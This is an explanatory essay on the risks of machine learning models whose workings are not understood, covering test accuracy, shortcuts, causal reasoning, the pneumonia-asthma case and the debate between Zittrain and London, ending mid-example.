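# The risks of machine learning models that work without explained mechanisms, and the case for causal understanding

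## What it means for a model to work without an explanation

In machine learning, engineers collect examples whose answers they already know, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match those answers. People use such models to forecast the weather, read medical scans and write text, and many of the models are accurate although nobody can say why their predictions hold or how they produce them. A model is opaque if people can measure its outputs but do not understand how it reaches them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this situation with physics and chemistry, where reliable technology usually grew out of theory. In deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, researchers have made progress mostly by trying things and keeping what scores well. Researchers disagree about how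 dangerous that is and whether developers should explain a model before relying on it, partly because they use words like "explain" and "unpredictable" to mean different things.

### Fitting a model and scoring it

Suppose a large school sets homework on an online platform that logs each pupil's hours on problem sets, number of attempts at each answer and login days. The school wants to predict early in the year which pupils will finish with a mark of 75 or more. In this example, as in *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), pupils who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades.

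The school has 5,000 past records. An engineer sets aside 1,000 of them at random and trains a neural network on the other 4,000. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. The weights start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's forecasts are from the true marks, and the training algorithm repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The engineer then tests the network on the 1,000 records that were set aside. According to Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, people normally accept the model if it does well on this test set, and usually deploy it. If it doesn't, they change the settings and train again.

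Say the network is right about 900 of the 1,000 pupils. Its held-out accuracy, the share of correct outputs on data kept back from training but drawn from the same source, is 90 per cent. In symbols, the engineer has measured the average error on n held-out cases,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ a pupil's log, yᵢ the true result and ℓ the penalty for a wrong forecast. What the school wants is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the cases that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that together let the measured error stand in for the expected one. The held-out records must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there must be enough of them.

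A large enough test set is easier to get than one that stays independent of the models being tested. With 1,000 records, chance variation in the sample would move the score by about two percentage points either way. Independence weakens as the test set is reused. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if an engineer tries many models on one test set and keeps the best, its score will understate the true error, sometimes substantially.

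The condition about a single distribution matters most for this subject. A distribution is how often each combination of log and result occurs. The 90 per cent is an estimate for pupils at this school, on this platform and under this timetable. Anyone who applies it to another school assumes that nothing relevant differs there, and the score is no evidence for that assumption. The assumption fails when the data a model is used on differ from the data used to train and test it, which is called distribution shift. One partial remedy is external validation, or testing the finished model on data from places or times that played no part in building it. For example, the engineer could test the model on a second school's records, but the result would apply only to that school and not to a third.

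### Three separate kinds of ignorance

The school's network can lack an explanation in more than one sense.

People may not know the mechanism in the world, meaning the causal process that makes the predicted relation hold. For example, if pupils who work fewer hours get better marks, a likely reason is that aptitude for the subject both shortens the work and raises the mark. Lange and Kording stress that more records of the same kind will not settle the cause in such cases. That takes outside knowledge of the topic or a different kind of data, such as experimental results.

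They may also not know the mechanism in the model, which is the computation by which the trained network turns a log into a forecast. The network might rely on hours, attempts or log-in days. All the weights can be inspected, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, but there are too many for anyone to work out a rule from them.

Finally, they may not know why training produced that computation and not another with an equally good score, even though engineers wrote the training procedure and its update rule fits on one line. Stein and Raidl call this gap "learning opacity". They attribute it to the way small differences in the starting weights can grow during training, to the feedback by which each update depends on the ones before, and to sensitivity to the training data. Because networks could hardly learn as they do without these properties, Stein and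 Raidl suspect that part of the opacity may be irreducible. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that it is still unclear which correlations networks pick up during training and how they do so.

None of these pieces of knowledge supplies the others, and a stripped-down version of the school makes this easy to check. Let half the pupils have high aptitude (A = 1) and half low (A = 0). Let weekly hours be H = 6 − 3A and the final mark M = 50 + 30A + 2H. The able pupils then work 3 hours and score 86, and the others work 6 hours and score 62. An engineer who sees only hours and marks would fit the formula

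M = 110 − 8H,

and it would be exactly right for every pupil in the records. Here the mechanism in the model is completely known, since anyone can do the sum. Yet a teacher who took the formula as advice would cut a struggling pupil's hours from 6 to 3 and expect a mark of 86. The pupil would get 56, six points worse than before.

Understanding what causes a pattern also doesn't reveal how a model predicts it. Teachers who know that aptitude lies behind the pattern still don't know whether the network uses hours or log-in days. And an engineer who has traced the forecasts to log-in days still doesn't know why training produced a network that uses them. A second run from different starting weights might have produced one that uses hours.

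The teacher confused an observation with an intervention. An observation records the value a variable happens to have, whereas an intervention sets that value from outside. A causal model describes which variables influence which, so it can be used to calculate the effects of interventions. The two equations for H and M are a small causal model. The average mark given H = 3 is 86, because only able pupils choose to work 3 hours. If the school imposes 3 hours on everybody, which is usually written do(H = 3), the average mark is 71, because half the pupils score 86 and the other half 56. The fitted formula returns 86 in both cases.

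A structural causal model, the standard formal version, has an equation of this kind for each variable, Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ is the variable's direct causes within the model and Uᵢ is influences from outside it. The model is only as good as its equations. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) note in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that observational data alone cannot in general identify a single correct causal diagram. They also give a medical example of the teacher's mistake, in which a readable model attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to the concepts "smoker" and "cough", which could lead someone to think that less coughing would mean less cancer.

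Even a model built from explicit mechanisms can predict well without explaining much. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) compared two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos, one with 13 free parameters and one with 3. They asked which rates of protein synthesis and breakdown were compatible with the observed length of the cycle. About 85 per cent of the combinations they scanned could be made to fit in the detailed model, against about 2 per cent in the small one, which also used an extra laboratory measurement. When nearly any combination fits, a good fit is weak evidence for the model's mechanism. They conclude that a model can be trustworthy for forecasting but uninformative about causes. The same reasoning applies to the school.

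### Shortcuts

Suppose the school's advanced class receives its problem sets on Mondays and everyone else on Thursdays. The day of a pupil's first log-in will then predict the final mark rather well. The log-in day is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. If the school releases all problem sets on Mondays next year, a network that relies on the log-in day will forecast high marks for nearly everyone. The new timetable is the distribution shift, and the network fails under it because it relies on the shortcut.

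A model can score well on held-out data without having learned the intended rule. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the positions changed it did no better than random guessing, because it had used location and ignored shape. Rules based on shape, location or a count of white pixels would all have passed any test that kept the original arrangement, so such tests could not have told them apart. This general problem is called underspecification, and it occurs when training and testing cannot distinguish between models that will behave differently in use.

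*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that shortcuts have no agreed formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines them by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. Under this definition, nobody can identify a shortcut from the training data alone, because the definition also depends on the deployment data. Researchers also use a causal definition, under which a shortcut is any feature whose correlation with the answer is not causal. The log-in day would then be a shortcut even at a school that never changed its timetable.

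A shortcut in the data does not always make a model fail. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) distinguishes the presence of a shortcut, its adoption in training and the eventual failure, each of which has its own conditions. In the simple mathematical model that the paper analyses, the fitted weights can shift towards a shortcut while the stable feature still dominates and the classifications stay correct.

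### Error rates and unforeseen failures

A model that is wrong about one pupil in ten can still be predictable. The school can expect about 100 mistakes in the next 1,000 forecasts and ask tutors to check the doubtful ones. In this dispute, a failure is unpredictable if nobody could have said beforehand what kind of failure it would be or where it would occur. The Monday collapse would qualify if no one could have known that the network relied on log-in days. If the engineer had written down that forecasts might go wrong when the release day changed, the collapse would have been a foreseen risk, whether or not the school acted on the note.

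*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives instructions for labelling the failures of AI agents that can also be used to judge whether such a note is specific enough. A label has to describe observable behaviour and be reusable for the same failure elsewhere, and it can't be as vague as "poor performance". "Forecasts high marks for everyone after a change of release day" meets this standard, while "The model may be inaccurate on new data" does not.

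Systems with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how easy it is to predict where they will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with imaginary systems that all succeed 62.5 per cent of the time. *PredictaBoard* (2025) measures this predictability using an assessor, a function that takes a single question and returns the probability that the main model will answer it correctly. An assessor at the school might learn that forecasts are poor for pupils who joined mid-year. It would need no knowledge of mechanisms to do this, so some failures can be predicted without being explained. But an assessor fitted to past cases can itself become unreliable after a distribution shift.

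Ordinary software testing starts from a list of the ways a program can fail, with a test for each. *AI Assurance* (2026) argues that nobody can complete that list in advance for an AI system, and that test suites will miss some failures that no one thought to look for. It proposes deliberate attempts to break the system, open-ended trial runs and monitoring across versions, none of which requires explaining how the model works.

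It is hard to establish that nobody could have named the cause of a failure in advance. Almost any cause looks obvious afterward, and a failure that a careful tester would have found is evidence more of poor testing than of opacity. The most useful evidence is therefore a prediction recorded before the outcome.

### What counts as an explanation

An interpretable model is one whose own workings people can follow, such as the formula M = 110 − 8H. The concept bottleneck models that De Felice and colleagues set out to improve are more elaborate. They first translate the raw input into concepts with human names and then predict from those concepts, so a person can correct a wrong concept and see the output change.

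An after-the-fact explanation adds a second, simpler account of the opaque model without changing the model itself. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the usual method as building a model that people can understand and that mimics the black box's results. For the school, such a tool might attribute each good forecast to low hours. It could match the network's outputs on every past pupil and still be wrong about what the network relies on, because low hours and Monday log-ins occurred together in the records.

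Mechanistic interpretability is research that identifies a model's internal computations and checks them by intervening on them. A researcher might look for units inside the network that respond to the log-in day, switch them off and see whether the forecasts change. Switching them off is essential because it tests whether the forecasts depend on that information. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity, could show only that the log-in day is present somewhere in the network. Even after a successful experiment, the school would still not know why some pupils finish their homework faster, because the experiment would explain only the mechanism in the model.

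### The two claims at issue

The case for explanation rests on two claims. The first is that unexplained models fail in ways people cannot foresee. This favours explanation only if such failures are more frequent or more serious than in models whose mechanisms people understand. A high error rate does not establish this, and neither does finding a shortcut that did no harm. The worry about a growing "intellectual debt", the stock of answers in use that nobody can explain, depends on this first claim.

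The other claim is that understanding would improve foresight, so that people with a causal model, or with a tested account of a network's computation, would predict failures that equally careful testing misses. This could be false even if the first claim is true, for instance if the available explanations are too incomplete or too often wrong. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports the view that people can establish a model's reliability without understanding its inner workings. It also cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about, and not by opacity itself. If she is right, research on the pupils might help the school more than research on the network.

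## The argument that unexplained answers create a debt, and the reply that testing is enough

The term "intellectual debt" comes from Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) wrote that people run up this debt when they accept a machine's answers without independently looking for the theories behind them. The essay, published in July 2019 and republished as a chapter of a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI (Zittrain, 2022), supports the claim that unexplained models fail in ways people cannot foresee. A few months before it appeared, the philosopher Alex John London had defended a nearly opposite view, that careful testing is better evidence than an explanation where people know little about causes.

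### Answers first, explanations later

Zittrain begins with medicines, which drug companies have long searched for by trial and error. Regulators can approve a drug that works in trials even if nobody knows how it works. The package insert for modafinil, which keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Nobody could explain how aspirin worked from the late nineteenth century until the late twentieth. Zittrain compares this to a loan, because patients get the benefit at once and the explanation comes later or never. He doesn't object to such borrowing in principle, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown.

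His next premise is that machine learning finds answers in much the same way, and can do so in almost any field with enough data. A practice once limited to one industry then becomes common everywhere.

An unexplained drug that has passed its trials has better support than an unexplained model that has passed its test. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so it can show that taking the drug causes the improvement even if the steps in between are unknown. A model's accuracy on held-out data shows only that its forecasts correlate with outcomes in data from one source.

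The word "debt" comes from software engineering, where programmers incur "technical debt" when they change a system in a hurry and leave it more complicated than before. In Zittrain's example, the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software in 2012, and millions of customers then could not withdraw money or check their balances. The bank owned the software it had to repair, but Zittrain thinks intellectual debt can also build up between systems with different owners, where nobody is in charge of it.

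In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), a magazine version of the essay, he asks readers to worry about AI when it gets things right as well as when it goes wrong. People build a reliable model into larger systems, stop checking it, and dismiss the experts who could have noticed its mistakes.

The first danger he describes is that when nobody knows how a system works, it is hard to predict how it will handle a case unlike its training data. He concedes that a broad enough training set would leave few cases unusual, but answers that an attacker can still construct inputs that no ordinary user would produce, such as a slightly altered photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels as guacamole. Such attacks prove that failing inputs exist, but they don't show how often a hospital or a school will encounter one when nobody is looking for it.

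### Interactions between systems

Zittrain's second worry is that models will take in data produced by other models, and that systems that each work well alone may behave badly together. He compares this to drugs, where he says the number of tests for harmful interactions must grow exponentially as the number of unexplained drugs increases.

The growth is exponential if interactions among any combination of systems matter, but not if only interactions between pairs do. A set of n systems has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible combinations, since each system can be either present or absent.

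| Systems (n) | Pairs, n(n − 1)/2 | Combinations, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

If one test takes a minute, testers could check every pair among 50 systems in less than a day, but checking every combination would take about two billion years. So testing remains practical if problems arise only between two systems at a time, but nobody can test every combination if problems can arise from any group.

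Knowing how the systems connect can reduce the number of combinations to test. If engineers establish that the 50 systems form ten separate groups of five, with nothing passing between groups, they need to test only 10 × 2⁵ = 320 combinations. This is probably the clearest case in which understanding does something that more testing cannot. But the engineers can find out which system feeds which without explaining how any model works internally.

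Zittrain's own example involves no machine learning at all. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest unused copy of a textbook on fly genetics was on sale at Amazon for just over $1.7 million. Two sellers were adjusting their prices automatically. One set its price at 99.83 per cent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by

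0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million in about 41 days. Each rule was harmless alone, and anyone who knew both could have predicted the result with one multiplication. Apparently, neither seller had considered the rules together. Eisen later worked out both rules from the prices alone. The case supports Zittrain's point that interactions can surprise people, but it is not evidence that opacity inside a model causes the surprise.

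### Theories as warnings

Third, Zittrain fears that research will move generally from basic science towards applied technology. Companies hold much of the data needed for useful predictions, and may be content with an answer that works. If a company keeps its model private, academics who would like to explain its answers may never see it. If public funders also start to reward answers over theories, university researchers will follow. Zittrain offers little data on this shift, and answers that work can also prompt research. He says himself that explaining aspirin gave scientists leads for better painkillers.

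He thinks the loss matters because people with a theory can tell early when it stops working well. He doesn't explain how, but the school example from the previous section can show it. Aptitude (A) determined weekly hours by H = 6 − 3A, the mark was M = 50 + 30A + 2H, and a formula fitted to the records alone was M = 110 − 8H. Suppose the school hires tutors who help the weaker pupils finish their problem sets in 3 hours instead of 6. A teacher who knows the two equations can give an aptitude test in September and notice that pupils with A = 0 are now working 3 hours. The first equation no longer holds, and the fitted formula depended on it. If the second equation still holds, these pupils will score 56. The formula gives 86, and a teacher who has only the formula may not find the error until the marks arrive in June.

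Raising the alarm doesn't require a theory. A program with no concept of aptitude could compare this year's log-in data with last year's and detect that nobody works 6 hours any more. But it could not show the teacher whether the change mattered, or in which direction the forecasts would go wrong. The teacher's advantage also depends on the equations being true. If they had been plausible but false, she might have trusted them for longer than she would have trusted a bare formula, a danger London emphasizes.

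### London's case for testing

London was answering people who wanted medical AI to justify its advice as a good human expert would. He accepts that this is fair to ask of structural engineers, who know nearly everything that affects whether a bridge will stand. A sound explanation of their design is therefore good evidence that the bridge will hold. Doctors know far less about what determines whether a treatment will work. They prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain, and some treatments backed by persuasive theories have harmed patients. London argues that in such a field, the result of a rigorous trial is often more reliable than the theory meant to explain it. Demanding the theory can then delay the trial or replace it.

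He also argues that doctors cannot fully explain their decisions either. A doctor who adjusts a treatment to a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations she may be unable to put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might judge differently. Researchers can at least measure a program's accuracy and improve it.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 people screened have a disease. An opaque model detects 95 per cent of them and a readable one 90 per cent. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses 25 more sick people. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit to patients makes up for the risk.

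He also objects to readable models because most are built from associations, just as opaque ones are, and someone who can read an association may mistake it for a cause. The teacher in the previous section did this with the formula M = 110 − 8H.

The safeguards he proposes resemble the rules for prescription drugs. A regulator would approve a model for a stated task, as it approves a drug for a stated condition, and discourage other uses. Developers would test the model on several data sets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and look for conditions under which it becomes inaccurate. Before hospitals adopted it, researchers would compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and measure results that matter to patients. Hospitals would keep auditing it as their practice changed.

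This standard is much stricter than a good held-out score, so London's position doesn't support a developer who has only such a score. The standard also suits some models better than others. A regulator can write down the single task of a program that reads retinal photographs, but nobody can run a trial for every task that users might think of giving a general language model.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position "reliabilism". As he describes it, doctors accept drugs whose physiological mechanism is unknown once the benefit is established, so to be consistent they should accept opaque models on the same terms. Many medical professionals agree, according to Grote, and the US Food and Drug Administration classifies such models as medical devices.

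### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as a protection

Both sides use the same case from the 1990s, a large American project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that weights each feature and adds up the results. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

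The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than the general population. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, asthmatics were in much greater danger than other patients.

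Some invented figures show how this could have killed people. Suppose 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die under the usual intensive treatment and 20 in 100 would die if sent home. A model trained on the records learns

P(death | asthma) = 0.05,

while the hospital that must decide whom to admit needs

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.20.

If the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8 per cent, it sends the asthmatics home, and deaths among them rise from 5 to 20 in every 100. A held-out test drawn from the same records could not reveal this, because the asthmatics in the test set had also received intensive care. Rating asthma as protective would therefore have improved the model's score.

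The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing that feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might learn to send them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

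Caruana and colleagues take the episode as evidence for readable models. A dangerous pattern had got past the accuracy scores, and people found it because they could read a rule. They returned to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients of whom 1,542 had died, and fitted a model that adds up separate curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is whether the patient died, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two features acting together. The function g converts the expected outcome E[y], which is the probability of death, to the scale on which the curves and surfaces are added. A doctor can look at every curve and surface and redraw one that seems wrong. The 46 features gave 1,035 possible pairs, and the fitted model used ten of those pairs.

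The new model also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these other conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on this work, adds that the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The refusal to trust the networks therefore looks well judged, since the data did contain more such patterns than the one the researchers had found. Inspection was also limited, because people had read the rule-based system to learn about the networks and had found only some of the patterns in the data.

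London reads the case differently. He says the model was right about asthmatics' risk of dying under standard care, and would even have been useful for finding patients who die despite the usual treatment and might need more. The mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without admission. The records could not show that for anyone, because every patient's outcome reflected the care they had received. Correcting the asthma weight does not fix this problem for the other features. In his view, the lesson is to work out which decisions a data set can support, validate the model for those, and use it for nothing else.

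These readings are compatible, and both describe a failure that high accuracy would have hidden. They differ over what would have prevented it. Someone who asked at the start whether the records showed the risk of untreated patients would have foreseen the whole class of error without inspecting any model, though not which patients it would affect. The readable rule showed which patients were affected, but it alarmed doctors only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Without that knowledge, they might have accepted the rule as a discovery.

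London's safeguards include a prospective trial, which would probably also have exposed the error, but only by sending some asthmatics home. With the invented figures, if a trial sent 50 of them home, we would expect 10 to die, compared with two or three under usual care. Reading the rule exposed the error without putting any patients at risk. This is a good reason to inspect a model before a trial, even for someone who thinks the trial must be the final test.

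Nobody demonstrated that the networks had learned the asthma pattern. According to the 2015 paper, if the rule-based system had learned it, the networks "certainly" had too, while Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says only that the network "probably did". The project never used the networks to decide on admissions, so the case describes a danger that people avoided and gives no count of patients harmed.

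### Readable models and required explanations

London's charge of lethal prejudice depends on readable models being less accurate, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes. In many medical problems, the data are tables of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. She argues that simple models can do about as well as deep networks on such data if it is properly prepared. A readable model also makes it easier for its makers to notice faults in the data, so their next version may be more accurate than an opaque model. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports her conclusion that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no interpretable model can match it.

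The pneumonia results fit Rudin's view. Caruana and colleagues' readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two opaque methods and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them roughly level with the readable model. So on this problem the readable model lost little or no accuracy. Medical images are a harder case for Rudin. She and a co-author point to several readable image models that lost little accuracy, but Grote observes that nearly all the recent breakthroughs in medical AI have come from deep learning.

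Her argument answers London's objection about accuracy. It is a weaker answer to his worry that readers will mistake associations for causes, because the new pneumonia model was readable but still wrong about how asthma affects an untreated patient.

Rudin rejects after-the-fact explanations of opaque models because they may be unfaithful to what the models do. Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) make the same point about medicine. According to Grote, they argue that healthcare professionals should be wary of such explanations and pay attention to whether a model is safe and effective. A law that merely required an explanation with every output could therefore fail both London's standard and Rudin's, since a developer could comply by adding an unfaithful explanation.

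Babic and colleagues still think understanding is sometimes needed. They argue that a fair system for deciding which patients to treat first must rely on clinically meaningful variables, and checking this requires knowing which variables the model uses.

### Accuracy and patients' health

Hatherley and colleagues call London's comparison with unexplained drugs a powerful argument against banning opaque models altogether. But the comparison doesn't show that an opaque model is as good as a readable one. They also think London is too quick to assume that accurate outputs make patients healthier, since a diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it.

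In the earlier screening example, the opaque model detected 475 of the 500 sick people and the readable one detected 450. If doctors act on 80 per cent of the opaque model's correct alerts and 90 per cent of the readable model's, 380 people get treatment with the opaque model and 405 with the readable one, so the less accurate model helps more patients. The opaque model would help more only if doctors acted on more than about 85 per cent of its correct alerts.

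These percentages are made up, and Hatherley and colleagues don't supply real ones. They do cite research on "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts are more likely to do this in their own field, as are people who find the program opaque. Hatherley and colleagues also cite interviews with pathologists. Some wanted a model to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. For the second group, knowing why the model marked an area could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

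London has a fair answer to much of this. He asked for trials that measure patients' health, and such a trial would account for the alerts that doctors ignored. If the readable model led to better care, the trial would favour it, and London would have no reason to object. The criticism is more damaging to people who cite him to justify choosing the most accurate model. Readable models can also disappoint in use. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in.

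Grote's own objection is to the comparison with drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that the drug's effect will carry over to ordinary practice, although philosophers of science dispute how far it does. A model's performance may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city if that hospital uses a different camera or labels its data differently. One successful trial is therefore weaker evidence that a model will work elsewhere than it would be for a drug.

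London could reply that each hospital is a new use and needs its own validation. That is consistent with his safeguards but expensive. A model that runs in 200 hospitals and changes twice a year would need 400 local checks a year, and more if hospitals replaced equipment between checks. An explanation of which changes mattered could reduce that number, if it were correct.

Grote also raises the problem that a trial measures average performance. A doctor who knows that a model is right 95 per cent of the time still doesn't know whether it is wrong about this patient. If she can't see what the forecast depends on, she has little basis for overruling it and is left to defer to it.

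Grote also considers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma's broader form of reliabilism. They would trust a model based on validation, robustness tests, its record in earlier use and expert knowledge. Grote finds the list sensible but too vague to apply, because it sets no minimum accuracy or robustness.

He thinks transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new data, and that very simple models may not be feasible for tasks such as reading scans. He prefers designs that combine deep learning with parts people can follow. His main example is a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. His preference rests on an expectation about how doctors and such models will work together. Writing in 2023, he knew of no study that had tested whether after-the-fact explanations benefit medical professionals in realistic clinical conditions.

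### Debts that nobody may be able to repay

Calling an unexplained answer a debt implies that someone could, in principle, explain it later. The philosopher David Weinberger has suggested that some natural regularities may have no theory behind them, or at least none that people could write down like Newton's law of gravity, though a powerful enough computer might still predict them. If he is right, requiring a full explanation before use would permanently rule out some accurate models.

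Zittrain finds the idea fascinating but draws a gloomier conclusion from it. He expects that people will themselves build such systems, which other AI systems will be able to predict but nobody will understand.

Weinberger's suggestion weakens the case for explanation less than it may seem to. The doctors in the pneumonia project had no complete theory of who dies of pneumonia. They knew that asthma makes the disease more dangerous and that intensive care saves lives, which was enough to reject the asthma rule. Partial knowledge of causes can expose an error even where no compact theory exists, but it protects much less against errors that involve causes nobody has studied.

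Software researchers have described a similar debt in programs written by AI systems. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, defines it as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. New engineers may accept generated code without ever learning how the system works, while experienced ones may remember only how it worked before it changed. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources from practitioners and found reports that such gaps can grow unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. These gaps were easier to fix than gaps in understanding a neural network, because the people involved could have read the code but could not have read a network's weights in the same way.

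Ginac turns the worry into a testable prediction. Among otherwise similar organisations, those that rely more on AI should take longer to diagnose failures that no maintainer understands, even if they have no more defects. He proposes a study, but nobody has run it yet.

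## What theory says test accuracy leaves open

Zittrain and London agree that a good held-out score doesn't make a model safe to use. They disagree about what else people need to know, and mathematics can settle part of that disagreement. Since 2020, researchers have published several theorems about facts that a test cannot establish, however many records the tester collects. How far these theorems support the case for explanation depends on their assumptions, and people often draw broader conclusions than those assumptions justify.

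### Models that tie on the test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define underspecification as a property of a training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model. The pipeline starts with a class F of possible models, takes training data from a distribution P, and returns one model f with a low expected error R(f) on P. Write F* for all the models whose expected error is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest in the class:

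F* = {f ∈ F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}.

The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many members of F*. A held-out test can establish that a model belongs to F*, which guarantees a level of average performance on future data from P. The test can't identify which member the engineer has, but this is harmful only if the members behave differently on data that doesn't come from P.

Suppose half of a factory's pumps will break down this year, and its engineers want to predict which ones. A worn bearing causes breakdowns, and its presence or absence matches the outcome for 90 per cent of pumps. Red paint also matches the outcome for 90 per cent, but only because the supplier of most of the bad pumps happened to paint them red. Among pumps with the same outcome, the two signals' errors are independent. Later the supplier starts choosing colours at random, and red paint then matches the outcome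 for only 50 per cent of pumps.

| Which signal matches the outcome | Share of pumps in training | Share after the paint changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 45% |
| Bearing only | 9% | 45% |
| Paint only | 9% | 5% |
| Neither | 1% | 5% |

In training, a model that uses only the bearing is right for 81 + 9 = 90 per cent of pumps, and so is a model that uses only the paint. When the two signals disagree, each is right half the time, so a model that uses both and chooses at random in those cases also scores 90 per cent. No model can do better with these two features, and a larger test set would only measure the same 90 per cent more precisely. After the paint changes, the bearing model still scores 90 per cent, the model that uses both scores 70 and the paint model scores 50.

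Since these models all have the same score, which one the factory gets may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in working systems by retraining them with different random seeds.

They distinguish such ties from what they call structural failures, in which the misleading feature improves the score. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. If the paint had matched the outcome for 92 per cent of the training pumps, the most accurate model would have followed the paint, and an engineer who picked the highest score would have picked the wrong model every time. When the models tie, the factory can insist on the bearing without losing held-out accuracy, but in the structural case it would lose two points. Retraining can also expose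 a tie, because some copies will follow the bearing and others the paint, but it would not expose a structural failure, because every copy would have the same fault.

Testing is still useful. D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests", in which testers compare results across groups, change the test data in a chosen way, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. The factory could change the paint colour in 20 records and see whether the forecasts changed. This wouldn't require looking at the model's weights, but someone would have to think of testing the colour or else test every feature in turn.

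### The difference between observing and acting

Suppose half the pupils at a school attend a revision class (X = 1). Of those who attend, 80 per cent pass the exam (Y = 1), compared with 20 per cent of the others. The head wonders whether to make the class compulsory.

In model A, chance alone decides who attends, and the class helps pupils pass. A pupil has a 0.8 chance of passing if she attends and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. In model B, the class has no effect. A hidden fair coin H, which might stand for pressure from parents, determines both attendance and the chance of passing. If H = 1, the pupil attends and has a 0.8 chance of passing. If H = 0, she stays away and has a 0.2 chance.

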